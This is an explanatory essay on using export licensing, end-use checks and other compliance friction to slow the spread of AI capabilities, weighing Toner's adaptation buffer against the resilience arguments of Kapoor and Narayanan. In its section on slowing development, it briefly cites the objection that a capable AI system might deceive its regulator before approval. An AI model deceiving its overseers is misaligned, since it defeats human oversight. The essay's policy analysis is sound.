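# Compliance friction as a deliberate tool for slowing AI proliferation

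## How licences, paperwork and end-use checks slow the spread of a technology

Compliance friction is the time, cost, uncertainty and disclosure that a rule imposes on people it allows to proceed. A firm that wants to sell a controlled machine abroad may well get a licence, but first it has to fill in forms, name its customer, wait for officials to answer and perhaps pay a lawyer to find out the reason for a delay. Governments impose such procedures on new medicines, work with dangerous pathogens, exports of machine tools and, since October 2022, exports of the advanced chips used to train artificial intelligence (AI).

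Licences, paperwork and end-use checks usually exist to help officials tell acceptable buyers from dangerous ones. Some writers on AI policy think they could also be used to slow the spread of AI capabilities. The cost of reproducing a given capability falls quickly, so one that could help someone attack a power grid or engineer a virus may spread within a few years whatever governments do, but a slower spread would leave more time to prepare. People disagree about whether governments can deliberately slow the spread and how much doing so would burden everyone else.

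Compliance friction slows both proliferation (the spread of a potentially dangerous capability to actors who did not have it) and adoption (the spread of ordinary use among people, firms and countries). It affects both because most of the items involved are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military or harmful uses, and legitimate buyers such as hospitals fill in the same forms as front companies.

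Friction differs from a ban, which refuses the buyer outright, and from a tax, which raises the price by an amount the buyer can look up. A tax also gives the government revenue, whereas no one receives the time an applicant spends waiting. A technical safeguard differs from friction because it works inside the product itself. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) catalogues both safeguards and friction. One safeguard is a meter on the chip that would count its operations and halt it at a set limit, with no form or official involved. One form of friction is a know-your-customer check, in which a cloud company verifies who a client is, who owns the client and what the computing is for. A chip that ran only on a renewable licence would combine the two, because its owner would have to apply again at every renewal.

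Scholars of public administration have studied the same kind of friction in welfare offices and tax forms. Moynihan, Herd and Harvey (2014), in *Administrative Burden*, divide it into learning costs, psychological costs and compliance costs. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2020), in *Sludge Audits*, defines "sludge" as excessive or unjustified friction. In *Sludge and Ordeals*, he estimates that the US government imposed 9.78 billion hours of paperwork in 2015, but accepts that some of it serves legitimate ends, such as protecting the integrity of a public programme.

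### What friction does to an applicant who would be approved

The most obvious effect of licences, paperwork and end-use checks is delay. A buyer who gets a machine in September instead of June loses three months' use of it. The loss is greater where products age fast, because the machine is closer to obsolete when it arrives.

Licensing also has direct costs, and little of the money goes on the form itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that licenses dual-use exports, estimates that its application takes 29.4 minutes per response and costs the public nothing else. But in *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, an early 2026 survey by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, 35 percent of firms reported legal and consulting fees because of licensing delays and 42 percent reported the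 cost of holding stock. Forty percent had hired outside consultants or lawyers to help them get licences. These percentages are rough, because only 31 firms gave substantive answers and CSIS reached them through trade associations with an interest in faster licensing. Nearly all the firms were large and had full-time compliance staff. A small exporter without such staff may well pay more per shipment.

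Uncertainty about licensing times burdens sellers beyond the delay itself. A seller can write a known six-month delay into a contract, but not a delay of anywhere from two to twelve months. In the CSIS survey, 85 percent of firms said they now allow for licensing delays when they plan sales. The uncertainty continues after approval because BIS can revise, suspend or revoke any export licence without notice.

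Applicants must also disclose who is buying and why. The instructions for the US form are in *Supplement No. 1 to Part 748* of the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations. They require the quantity, the price, and the name and street address (not a post-office box) of the purchaser, any intermediary and the final recipient. The applicant must also describe the specific end use, and words such as "research" or "manufacturing" are too vague. A false statement voids the licence. Honest buyers may dislike handing over commercial plans, but of all these burdens, disclosure is the most likely to fall hardest on people with something to hide, whereas waiting affects everyone.

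These burdens deter some firms from applying at all. Several firms told CSIS that they had stopped pursuing certain opportunities because the timing had become too unpredictable, and a fifth of respondents were restructuring their business to avoid items in certain control categories. Abandoned sales do not appear in licensing statistics, so an agency could approve every application it received and still have stopped a good deal of trade.

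### One application, step by step

A US manufacturer that wants to sell servers with controlled chips to a data-centre operator abroad needs an export licence. This is a government's permission to send a controlled item to a named foreign recipient or give that recipient access to it. If the manufacturer does not know which control category the servers fall into, it can ask BIS, which has 14 days to answer. The manufacturer then files its licence application, and BIS registers it.

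The legal deadlines for processing a licence application run from its registration. They were set by an executive order of December 1995, the Federal Register's *Administration of Export Controls* (1995), and are now in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 750*, a part of the export regulations. Congress endorsed the procedure in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, but the GovInfo text shows that it did so as a "sense of Congress", a non-binding statement of opinion.

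BIS has nine days for a first review. It checks the classification and asks for missing papers, then approves the application, gives notice that it intends to deny it, returns it because no licence is needed, or refers it to other departments. Defense, Energy and State may each review any application. They have 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial, and a department that recommends denial must cite its legal basis. If the agencies disagree, the application goes through a series of increasingly senior committees.

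| Stage | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| First review by BIS | 9 | 9 |
| Recommendations from other departments | 30 | 39 |
| Decision by the chair of the Operating Committee | 14 | 53 |
| Time for a department to appeal | 5 | 58 |
| Vote of the Advisory Committee on Export Policy | 11 | 69 |
| Time to appeal | 5 | 74 |
| Vote of the Export Administration Review Board | 11 | 85 |
| Time to appeal to the President | 5 | 90 |

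The stages add up to 90 days, the deadline for BIS to resolve an application or refer it to the President. A department that sends no recommendation within its 30 days counts as having no objection. Part 750 has no matching rule for BIS, so if BIS runs past day 90, the manufacturer does not get a licence by default and has to keep waiting.

An application can take far more than 90 days without anyone missing a deadline, because the clock stops for many steps. It stops when the applicant agrees to a delay, which covers answering questions, supplying further information and negotiating conditions. It also stops for inspections of the buyer before the decision, requests that the buyer's government vouch for the end use, consultations with other governments under agreements that require them, certain notices to Congress, and security plans for satellite launches. Officials must ask for an inspection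 within five days of deciding that they need one, and must report their analysis within five days, but the regulation doesn't limit how long the inspection itself takes. The State Department has ten days to send its request to a foreign government, which has no deadline to reply.

If BIS intends to deny a licence, it sends the manufacturer its reasons and any changes that would lead it to reconsider. The manufacturer has 20 days to respond, and the denial becomes final on the 45th day unless BIS says otherwise. An approval generally lasts four years and covers only the goods, quantities, parties and uses on the application. The manufacturer must keep records and pass any conditions on to the buyer.

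### Checks on the buyer

An end-use check is an inspection, before or after shipment, of who holds an exported item and what it is used for. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) describes the process in five steps. An analyst searches shipping records, licence files and intelligence reports for risky transactions. The bureau then notifies the foreign government or company and arranges a visit through the US embassy. An officer goes to the site, looks for the item and collects evidence. The analyst records the result and a supervisor finalises the rating. Any follow-up comes last.

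Each check receives one of three ratings. "Favorable" means the buyer is keeping to the terms of the licence, and no further action follows. "Unfavorable" means the officer found signs of misuse or of diversion, in which a lawfully exported item passes to a forbidden user or use. BIS should then open an investigative lead and put the parties on an internal watch list, which brings closer screening of later applications. "Unverified" means the officer could not finish the check, perhaps because the company refused access or could not be found. Those parties also go on the watch list, and BIS may name them on a public Unverified List.

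The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Only 54 of them came before the licence decision, so the typical check does not delay the shipment. It deters through what a buyer expects to happen after a bad result, and auditors found gaps in that follow-up. In 94 unverified checks connected with Russia and Belarus from fiscal years 2022 and 2023, analysts left 15 of the parties off the watch list and added 23 others over a year after the check closed. The chance of a visit is also small, since BIS checks less than 1 percent of exported items a year. It had 25 enforcement officials stationed overseas in July 2026, when its head, Jeffrey Kessler, asked Congress for money to raise the number to 65 (Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*).

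### Queues, delays and limits

Waits for a licence can lengthen without any change in the rules. If an office receives 10 applications each week and clears 8, its backlog grows by 2 a week. After a year 104 applications are pending, so a new applicant waits 13 weeks (104 ÷ 8) for a decision. After two years the wait is 26 weeks. In general, if *a* applications arrive each week and officials clear a smaller number *c*, the backlog after *t* weeks is (*a* − *c*)*t* and the newest applicant waits (*a* − *c*)*t*/*c* weeks.

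Hiring enough people to clear 10 applications a week would stop the backlog from growing but leave it at 104. Clearing 12 a week would take another year to eliminate it. This calculation also leaves out applicants who give up as the wait grows. Their withdrawals stabilise the queue, but the people who leave are those with the least patience or the best alternatives, who are not necessarily the dangerous ones.

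A queue of this sort affects the spread of a technology differently from a fixed delay. Suppose buyers want 10 machines a week. One rule makes every buyer wait 13 weeks, however many apply. Another sets no waiting period, but officials can approve only 8 machines a week.

| Weeks since the start | Machines delivered with no rule | With a fixed 13-week delay | With a limit of 8 a week |
|---|---|---|---|
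| 26 | 260 | 130 | 208 |
| 52 | 520 | 390 | 416 |
| 65 | 650 | 520 | 520 |
| 104 | 1,040 | 910 | 832 |

The fixed delay shifts the adoption curve 13 weeks later without changing its shape. If *A*(*t*) machines would have reached buyers by week *t* without the rule, *A*(*t* − 13) reach them by then with it. The limit on throughput flattens the curve, and the shortfall keeps growing for as long as demand stays above the limit. In this example, the fixed delay holds back more machines than the limit for the first 65 weeks, and fewer after that.

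Whether a government should prefer the delay or the limit depends on the danger. If one recipient can do great harm, the limit gives little protection, because eight machines go out in the first week. If the harm depends on how much accumulates, as it may with the chips in a very large computing cluster, the limit gives more protection in the long run. Real licensing combines the two, since a mandatory review period delays every application and the number of licensing officers limits how many get through.

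### What the delay is for

People who argue about the same review may disagree about its purpose. CSIS treats the delay as an unwanted side effect. It accepts that sensitive exports need rigorous review, but considers the current problems mainly administrative and thinks more staff, enforced deadlines and better communication would ease them.

BIS accepts friction because careful vetting takes time. Kessler, a political appointee, told Congress that officials before the current administration had been "rubber-stamping" licences even for sensitive technologies. BIS does not present the delay as a benefit in itself, and its annual report calls an average of 62 days in 2025 expeditious.

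In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner supports "precautionary friction", whose purpose is to delay the wide availability of a dangerous capability. Her example is the gap of months or years between a company's private frontier model and an openly available equivalent. Licences and forms don't create that gap, so applying her idea to government paperwork extends it beyond her example. A government could plausibly use paperwork this way, given that Moynihan and colleagues argue in *Administrative Burden* that the level of burden is often a deliberate political choice.

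These motives would lead to different policies if officials could vet every applicant perfectly in an hour. CSIS and BIS would have no reason to keep an approved buyer waiting, but someone who wanted the delay itself still might, because defenders need the months it gives them.

Supporters of using friction to gain time argue that even a temporary delay is worthwhile if defenders use it to prepare. Toner calls this interval an adaptation buffer. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, counter that restriction may delay proliferation by a few months at most, so the urgent task is resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from misuse, whoever has the capability. According to CSIS, exporters argue that licensing should be fast and predictable because delay sends customers to foreign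 suppliers.

These positions overlap. Toner wants to use the time to build resilience, and Kapoor and Narayanan grant that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run. Much of their disagreement is factual: whether paperwork and review time change adoption much, whom they stop, and how often a delayed buyer switches to another supplier, product or country (substitution). They also disagree about whether the time gained will last as capabilities become cheaper to reproduce, and whether officials can aim a delay at the right people and end it when it is no longer needed.

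## The case for friction as a way to buy time

Toner accepts most of the argument for keeping dangerous AI away from attackers. She agrees that advanced models could make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release a new pathogen, that some people would try, and that a single attack might kill thousands or millions. But she rejects the conclusion that governments must permanently stop such models from spreading. She argues that a permanent regime would be "both ineffective and freedom-damaging", so she supports only a temporary delay.

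### Why permanent denial fails

Toner's argument depends on two cost trends. Training the world's best model gets more expensive over time, because each new leader uses more computing power. But once somebody has reached a given level of performance, the cost of matching it falls quickly. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Toner gave the example of AlexNet, an image-recognition system that was very hard to build in 2012 and is now cheap and easy to reproduce. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a high-end gaming chip in a couple of years.

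Toner distinguishes frontier targets from fixed-capability targets. A policy with a frontier target concerns the most advanced systems of the day, whatever they can do. Few companies can afford to build those systems, so officials have few to watch. A policy with a fixed-capability target is meant to restrict a particular ability, such as helping a novice make smallpox in a garage. Five years later, far more people can afford a system with that ability, and the ability may be just as dangerous. Terrorist misuse is a fixed-capability problem, so she expects nonproliferation to fail against it in the long run.

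She asks readers to imagine that the uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon kept shrinking. Inspectors could start by watching enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The inspections would become more invasive and less effective each year. Similarly, export controls might limit who can assemble hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, but they can't prevent someone from stacking eight in a basement.

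### The buffer as two dates

An adaptation buffer is the time between when people can forecast a specific dangerous capability and when it becomes widely available. During this time, defenders know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do. Toner suggests they could build the newest models into defensive software, screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, and help operators of power grids and water systems rework their security. She offers these as rough ideas, since she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity.

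The buffer is the time between when a capability is forecast and when it becomes widely available. Better forecasting lengthens the buffer, and so does friction, by delaying wide availability. AI companies contribute to better forecasting when they run trials of how much their models help people make biological weapons. If experts could forecast a capability clearly in January 2027 and it would otherwise become widely available in January 2028, a six-month delay would give defenders 18 months instead of 12.

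But a capability can spread by several routes, and *W* depends on the fastest. Suppose a company would release an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) with the capability in 18 months, while a group training its own model on imported chips would need 24. A six-month licensing delay on the chips would hold that group back until month 30, but it would add nothing to the buffer because anyone could still download the open model in month 18. Toner's "precautionary friction" applies to the release of models, which is the faster route in this example.

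Anthropic created this kind of buffer in April 2026 without any government paperwork. According to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, the company judged its model Mythos Preview too good at hacking for public release and gave it to about 50 industry partners first so they could strengthen their defences. The US government then imposed its own delays. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended two later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to postpone the full rollout of GPT-5.6.

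### Controls with no end date

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defends the nonproliferation that Toner rejects. It aims to keep catastrophic capabilities from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states, and proposes treating advanced AI chips much as governments treat enriched uranium.

Under their plan, anyone selling high-end AI chips would apply for a licence that identifies the chips, the recipient and any intended transfers. Sellers with a good record might earn an exemption, but would still have to report every resale or relocation. Enforcement officers would visit data centres to compare the chips on site with the declared inventory, and tamper-evident cameras would monitor the sites between visits. Officials would also verify that owners disposed of obsolete chips rather than quietly reselling them. The chips might also report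 their location and stop working without periodic authorisation.

In a second part of the plan, companies would protect a model's trained parameters, or weights, against terrorists and disloyal employees. Hendrycks and his co-authors do not ask for protection against the best state hackers, because they think this would take years and drive away foreign researchers. They also want an international ban on releasing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist, because nobody can recall weights once they are public.

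For models that the public uses through a company's service, Hendrycks and colleagues propose training the models to refuse dangerous requests, filtering inputs and outputs, and verifying customers. A verified virologist could then get help that the company would withhold from a new anonymous account. Governments would test these safeguards, but they suggest making developers liable instead of requiring a licence. They argue that best practice may change every year and that most agencies lack the expertise to keep up.

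None of these controls has an end date, and none is meant to cause delay. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect their licensing system to track chips "without stalling legitimate commerce". They want to find smugglers and refuse dangerous buyers, so they would consider a slow licence for an honest buyer a drawback, as BIS does.

Their main evidence that chip controls would work is a correlation of over 95 percent between the computing power used to train a model and its performance on standard tests. This is good evidence for a frontier target, because a group with few chips will struggle to match the leaders. It is weaker evidence for a fixed capability target, because reaching a fixed capability takes fewer chips each year. The ban on releasing weights is a better answer to Toner because it closes the quickest route to a dangerous model, though it would also become less effective as more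 groups became able to train such a model themselves.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, aims his proposal at the frontier. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, models it on the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. Members of his "Secure Chips Agreement" would export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that complied with the safeguards of a new international AI agency. He would build it up in four phases:

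1. Each chip gets a unique identity, and manufacturers, sellers and resellers report every transfer to a registry. Reports from six companies, including Nvidia and Google's parent Alphabet, would be enough to start.
2. A chain of custody shows who is responsible for each chip, and inspectors audit suppliers and data centres at random. If a chip goes missing, the last recorded holder answers for it.
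3. New chips carry hardware that can verify their location, limit how many of them a user can connect, or shut them down remotely.
4. Members withhold the most advanced chips from countries that stay outside the agreement.

A refusal would last until the country complied. Belfield thinks the threat would work because advanced chips go out of date within months or years, so a country cannot stockpile enough to stay competitive. The burden would also be narrow, as he and his co-authors estimated in earlier work that fewer than one in 400,000 chips are this advanced.

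Belfield concedes that his agreement would encourage smuggling, domestic chip industries and research into methods that need less computing power. That research could lower the cost of dangerous capabilities sooner. The plan also relies on progress continuing to require enormous amounts of computing power. The institutions might take years or decades to build, so they would probably arrive too late for a capability that is a year or two from spreading.

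### Why a small obstacle might be enough

Toner's and Belfield's arguments concern people who need expensive equipment or an advanced model. In *Levels of Friction*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz claims more generally that even a solvable obstacle can greatly reduce how often people do something. He ranks activities by friction, from 0 to 6. Level 0 covers things that happen automatically or with a heavy subsidy, level 1 things that are legal, common and easy, and level 2 things that are available but annoying. Levels 3 to 5 run from mildly illegal acts to those, such as terrorism, that governments would "move the world" to stop. Level 6 covers things that are physically impossible.

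Mowshowitz's main example is sports betting in the United States, which moved from level 2 to level 1 when it became available through phone apps. Participation rose sharply, and advertising filled sports broadcasts. He considers this a mistake but would not ban betting. He would allow it at physical locations, where it takes effort.

Mowshowitz also argues that a change in friction can alter an activity "in kind, not only degree". Applying for a job used to take enough effort that an employer could advertise a post and read the replies. AI has made applying so easy that, he says, public job portals for software jobs have become almost useless. Courts could be similarly overloaded if AI drafts the filings, since they rely on most people finding it too expensive and unpleasant to sue. Mowshowitz thinks society also relies on friction to deter attackers. Nobody can afford a complete defence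 against every determined fraudster or assassin, so people make attacks difficult enough that most would-be attackers don't bother. AI that does the difficult part for them would remove that protection, and a government might need to add new friction just to keep attacks from increasing.

Sports betting is weak evidence of how terrorists would respond to friction, since they are likely to be more persistent than casual bettors. The argument is more convincing for the novices who worry biosecurity experts, people who would never spend years learning virology but might misuse a model that made the work easy. Toner mentioned on the podcast that she knew of no one who had poisoned a city's water just beyond the treatment plant, although a commenter on her post recalled a professor explaining how easy it would be. Friction might explain the absence of such attacks, but so might a shortage of people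 who want to carry them out.

Mowshowitz considers friction bad by default, and where it is necessary he generally prefers a tax. He would keep ordinary uses of AI at level 1 and put the development of frontier models that "might kill everyone" at level 2. He would also want governments to be able to move that development quickly to level 3 or 4.

### Slowing development instead of spread

Some authors want to slow the development of AI itself, which is a different aim from slowing the spread of existing AI. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace listed regulating the production and trade of computing hardware as one way to do it. Grace also argued that the economic pressure behind a technology is weaker than people assume. For example, Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

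*Pause For Thought*, Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten summary of a 2023 debate about pausing AI, describes the version closest to deliberate paperwork. Under what he calls a "Regulatory Pause", an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration would fast-track small models and examine frontier models for signs of danger. He says supporters point out that regulators tend to be overcautious. San Francisco's housing officials, for example, approve very few houses, so few bad houses get built. Someone who fears that AI will destroy the world might welcome that much obstruction. Alexander names David Manheim and Thomas Larsen as having proposed versions of the policy. He also gives the objection that a sufficiently capable system might deceive the regulator or do harm before anyone approved it.

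More recent proposals to slow development rarely involve paperwork. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support international work on tools for slowing automated AI research if necessary. The letter refers to an "option to buy time" and does not call for a slowdown now. That month, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said developers might have to pace themselves so that society could "harden" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). In a September statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), state lawmakers asked the companies to agree on a pacing framework among themselves.

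Several of these proposals would leave adoption unchanged or speed it up. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, would halt dangerous advances while preserving access to current applications. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, wants any pacing to move staff and computing power from risky automated research into safety work and wider use of existing models. Mowshowitz, who endorsed the employees' letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, expects moving resources into safety work to increase use and sales.

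Withholding building permits is a less targeted form of friction. In July 2026 New York's governor suspended discretionary environmental permits for one year for data centres expected to draw more than 50 megawatts, according to WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*. A data centre may train new models or serve existing ones to customers, so a permit freeze can slow both development and adoption. IFP criticises broad bans on data centres for this reason.

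Friction on the spread of a finished model lengthens the adaptation buffer if it slows the fastest route. Slowing development lengthens the buffer only if experts have already forecast the capability, in which case a year's delay at the frontier adds a year. If nobody foresees the capability until a company has built it, the same delay postpones both the warning and wide availability by a year, so the buffer stays the same length.

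### Four conditions for buying time

Compliance friction gains time only if it delays an attacker's access to a dangerous model. A licensing office may hold up thousands of shipments without doing so, as the example of the open-weight release shows. It could also cause little delay if buyers can get the same item elsewhere.

The delay must also slow dangerous people at least as much as everyone else. Mowshowitz warns against making orderly, visible activities harder while disorderly alternatives become relatively easier. A chip licence would have this effect if honest buyers waited months while smugglers delivered in weeks. Defenders also need access, because a hospital or power company that waits for the newest model loses part of the time the rule was supposed to give it.

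Friction is useful only if falling costs take long enough to cancel it out. If the cost of a capability halves every year, a rule that doubles an attacker's expenses gains one year. New techniques could also end the delay abruptly. Toner gives the example of a discovery that suddenly makes publicly available models much better at hacking. Further controls on new models would then come too late.

Finally, people have to use the time that friction buys. Lawfare has urged the US administration to build up its technical staff while it has the chance. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that focusing on keeping models from bad actors may divert money and political attention from repairing the systems those actors would attack. In an 80,000 Hours interview with Toner, Rob Wiblin suggested that defences against engineered pandemics might prove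 so hard to build that stopping the spread of the models was "unfortunately the only option". Toner replied that the models would spread anyway, so most of the effort should go into resilience, even though it might fail.

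## The case for resilience instead of restricted access

Toner wants a temporary delay but would put most of the effort into defence. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, would invest in defence first and demand a strong justification for restricting access. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) makes this case and compares AI to earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the internet. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson admired the essay but asked what would follow if it were wrong and AI began to improve itself.

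Kapoor and Narayanan replied with a case for resilience in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Their case depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability, and on what defenders build. They also expect businesses to adopt AI slowly, but their case doesn't depend on this, because attackers can misuse a model without waiting for organisations to adopt it.

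### One chokepoint or many defences

Kapoor and Narayanan see no bottleneck in AI comparable to the enriched uranium that a nuclear bomb requires. Many organisations publish their code, data and training methods, and a government can easily afford to train a leading model. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. Malicious developers can also ignore a licensing requirement.

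A government that still wanted to keep a capability scarce would also have to restrict open-weight models, and even access to capable models that run on a company's own servers. It would need continuing authority over which models companies may release. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that officials could soon decide which research people may share. Like Toner, they expect monitoring to become more intrusive as training gets cheaper.

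Using compliance friction to restrict access to AI models creates a single point of failure. If someone leaked a model's weights or found a much cheaper way to train one, the protection could disappear at once, and a government that had relied on it would have few other defences. By contrast, a hospital that has patched its software and practised restoring its backups is safer whichever model an attacker uses.

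This argument gained some support in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, objected that similar capabilities were already available elsewhere. In an earlier test by the UK's AI Security Institute, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated multi-step cyberattack in two of ten attempts, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in three. Around the time of the order, two Chinese companies also released models that Krikorian considers comparable. Ten attempts are too few to rank the models, and Krikorian accepts that none of this proves parity with Mythos.

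Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is computer security. On the early internet, worms spread between computers and caused billions of dollars in damage, and 15-year-olds could take down major shopping sites. The main response was to test software automatically, improve patching and pay people to report flaws, rather than restrict access to computers. Defenders benefited from fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs to see what breaks. Attackers could download these tools too, but defenders had better access to the systems they were testing.

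This precedent is only partly reassuring. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that attackers had the advantage for a while and that many schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended today. A fuzzer also finds flaws but usually leaves a person to work out how to exploit them, whereas Mythos can do both.

In biology, Kapoor and Narayanan would focus on what an attacker needs besides information, such as materials, equipment and practical skill. They recommend screening synthetic biology orders better and tracking access to dangerous materials. These measures are also compliance friction, since an honest laboratory may have to identify itself and wait. The disagreement is partly about whether to add friction to getting DNA or to getting AI models.

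### What makes an intervention extraordinary

Kapoor and Narayanan describe three features of an "extraordinary" intervention:

- It is precautionary, meaning that it restricts people because of harm that officials expect but have not yet seen. It is more extraordinary if a less restrictive alternative would work.
- It limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm. For example, it may burden a company that makes a useful tool because a criminal could misuse it.
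- It bypasses the normal process of government, perhaps through an emergency declaration or executive order.

An intervention doesn't need all three features to count as extraordinary, but the more it has, the stronger the justification it needs. An ordinary chip licence is precautionary and burdens honest sellers, but Congress passed the law behind it. Kapoor and Narayanan call chip controls "a modest intervention" because countries routinely restrict sensitive exports, but they doubt that these controls do much to keep dangerous capabilities from becoming widely available. They also consider voluntary pre-release testing relatively mild, and say it could give defenders more time if done well.

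The June order had all three features. It responded to a reported way to bypass Fable's safeguards, cut off customers who had done nothing wrong, and relied on a power that, according to Reuters, the Commerce Department had never used in this way.

A waiting period designed to cause delay would also be hard to justify by these criteria, even if a legislature approved it, because it would burden honest applicants on purpose.

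### Licences and the concentration of power

Kapoor and Narayanan had opposed licensing since GPT-4 was a leading model. *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* criticised proposals to let only licensed organisations build the most advanced models. They noted that training an image classifier to a fixed standard became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. Training Falcon, one of the best open models at the time, took 384 chips and 60 days, which they estimated would cost less than $1 million. They concluded that licensing would delay proliferation by a few years at most. By 2026 they thought nonproliferation might delay it by only a few months.

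They also argued that licensing could do harm even if it worked, because it would leave a few companies in control. Thousands of applications built on the same model would share its security flaws. Employers that used the same AI tool might all reject the same job applicant. The companies would have great influence over what chatbots may say and over their own regulators. *AI as Normal Technology* adds that only researchers at those companies would have the access that some safety research requires.

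These objections apply most strongly to licences that only a few developers can get. Checking chip buyers need not reduce the number of companies that build models, though it could still favour large companies, which can more easily afford compliance staff.

Countries that depend on foreign models face a similar problem. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) describes access to frontier AI as increasingly part of a country's cyber defence, and warns that a country can lose that access. The Stimson Center expects countries that fear losing access to American models to turn to other suppliers, probably Chinese ones.

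### Adaptation as a complement to control

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) treats restriction and defence as complements. Some measures change which capabilities exist or who has them, while adaptation reduces the harm from a given capability at a given level of spread. The paper divides the path from an AI system to its damage into five stages and suggests measures just before each one. In one example, a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails that trick a weapons manufacturer's staff into giving access to secret files.

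| Stage | Type of measure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A company develops the model | Change the capability | Train the model to refuse harmful requests |
| Users get access to it | Control its spread | Release it to gradually larger groups |
| A criminal sends the emails | Avoidance | Make staff contact details harder to find |
| The criminal gets into the files | Defence | Limit which staff can open sensitive files |
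| A foreign state uses the stolen designs | Remedy | Keep misleading documents among the real ones |

Licensing chips or delaying a model's release affects the second stage. If that control fails, the measures in the last three rows still help. Suppose *N* hostile groups have a capability, each attempts an attack with probability *u*, an attempt succeeds with probability *s*, and a successful attack causes damage *L*. The expected damage is *N* × *u* × *s* × *L*. Controls on spread reduce *N*, avoidance reduces *u*, defence reduces *s* and remedies reduce *L*.

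If a control that held *N* at 10 fails and *N* rises to 1,000, expected damage rises a hundredfold. If defenders have meanwhile cut *s* from 20 percent to 2 percent, expected damage rises only tenfold. But a control that keeps defenders from using the model could make *s* higher than it would otherwise be.

Bernardi and colleagues recommend releasing frontier models in stages to give society more time to adapt. They compare restricting AI and adapting to it with climate policy, in which governments both cut emissions and prepare for warming. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) similarly recommends preparing for misuse of open-weight models while continuing to govern the models themselves.

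### Defences take time too

Defenders of friction reply that resilience also takes time, which a delay provides. As *Who Does Withholding Delay* (2026) points out, finding a software flaw protects nobody until someone has tested a patch and users have installed it. Krikorian reports that by late May 2026 Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws in 281 open-source projects, of which 97, or about 6 percent, had patches. He concludes that the real shortage is of people to sort and fix flaws, and that cutting off foreign users does not help them.

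The same figures also support a delay, since most of the disclosed flaws still had no patch. Krikorian himself says export controls can gain some time, but adds that "friction is not safety". His own company benefited from an earlier staged release, which gave the Firefox team access to Mythos Preview and let them fix 271 bugs the model had found in a single version of the browser.

Identity checks can give defenders access while delaying it for the general public. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (2026) describes OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives verified users models with stronger cybersecurity abilities. OpenAI said it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. A programme this broad lets far more defenders prepare than a small closed group does.

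How much a delay helps depends on the threat. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) suggest in *The Next Mythos Moments* that a few weeks might have been enough for software companies to patch the vulnerabilities Mythos found. Developing vaccines, stockpiling equipment and building resilient infrastructure take much longer. A delay of a few months would therefore do little against a biological threat unless governments had already begun these projects.

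Resilience may also work less well than its supporters hope. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds little concrete evidence that most resilience measures work against AI risks. It cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. Funding is small. The UK AI Security Institute awarded up to £4 million in grants for protecting societal systems, while private investment in generative AI reached $33.9 billion in 2024. More money might improve the defences, but it would also be risky for a government to rely on them alone.

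### How much effort each approach deserves

The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Toner finds that many people who call for nonproliferation really want to delay open releases by a year or two, prevent China from stealing American models and give defenders time. Kapoor and Narayanan could accept some of this, but they worry that restrictions will displace work on defence. A president can restrict a few companies without waiting for Congress, and the public may like burdening the companies that create the risk, whereas resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies.

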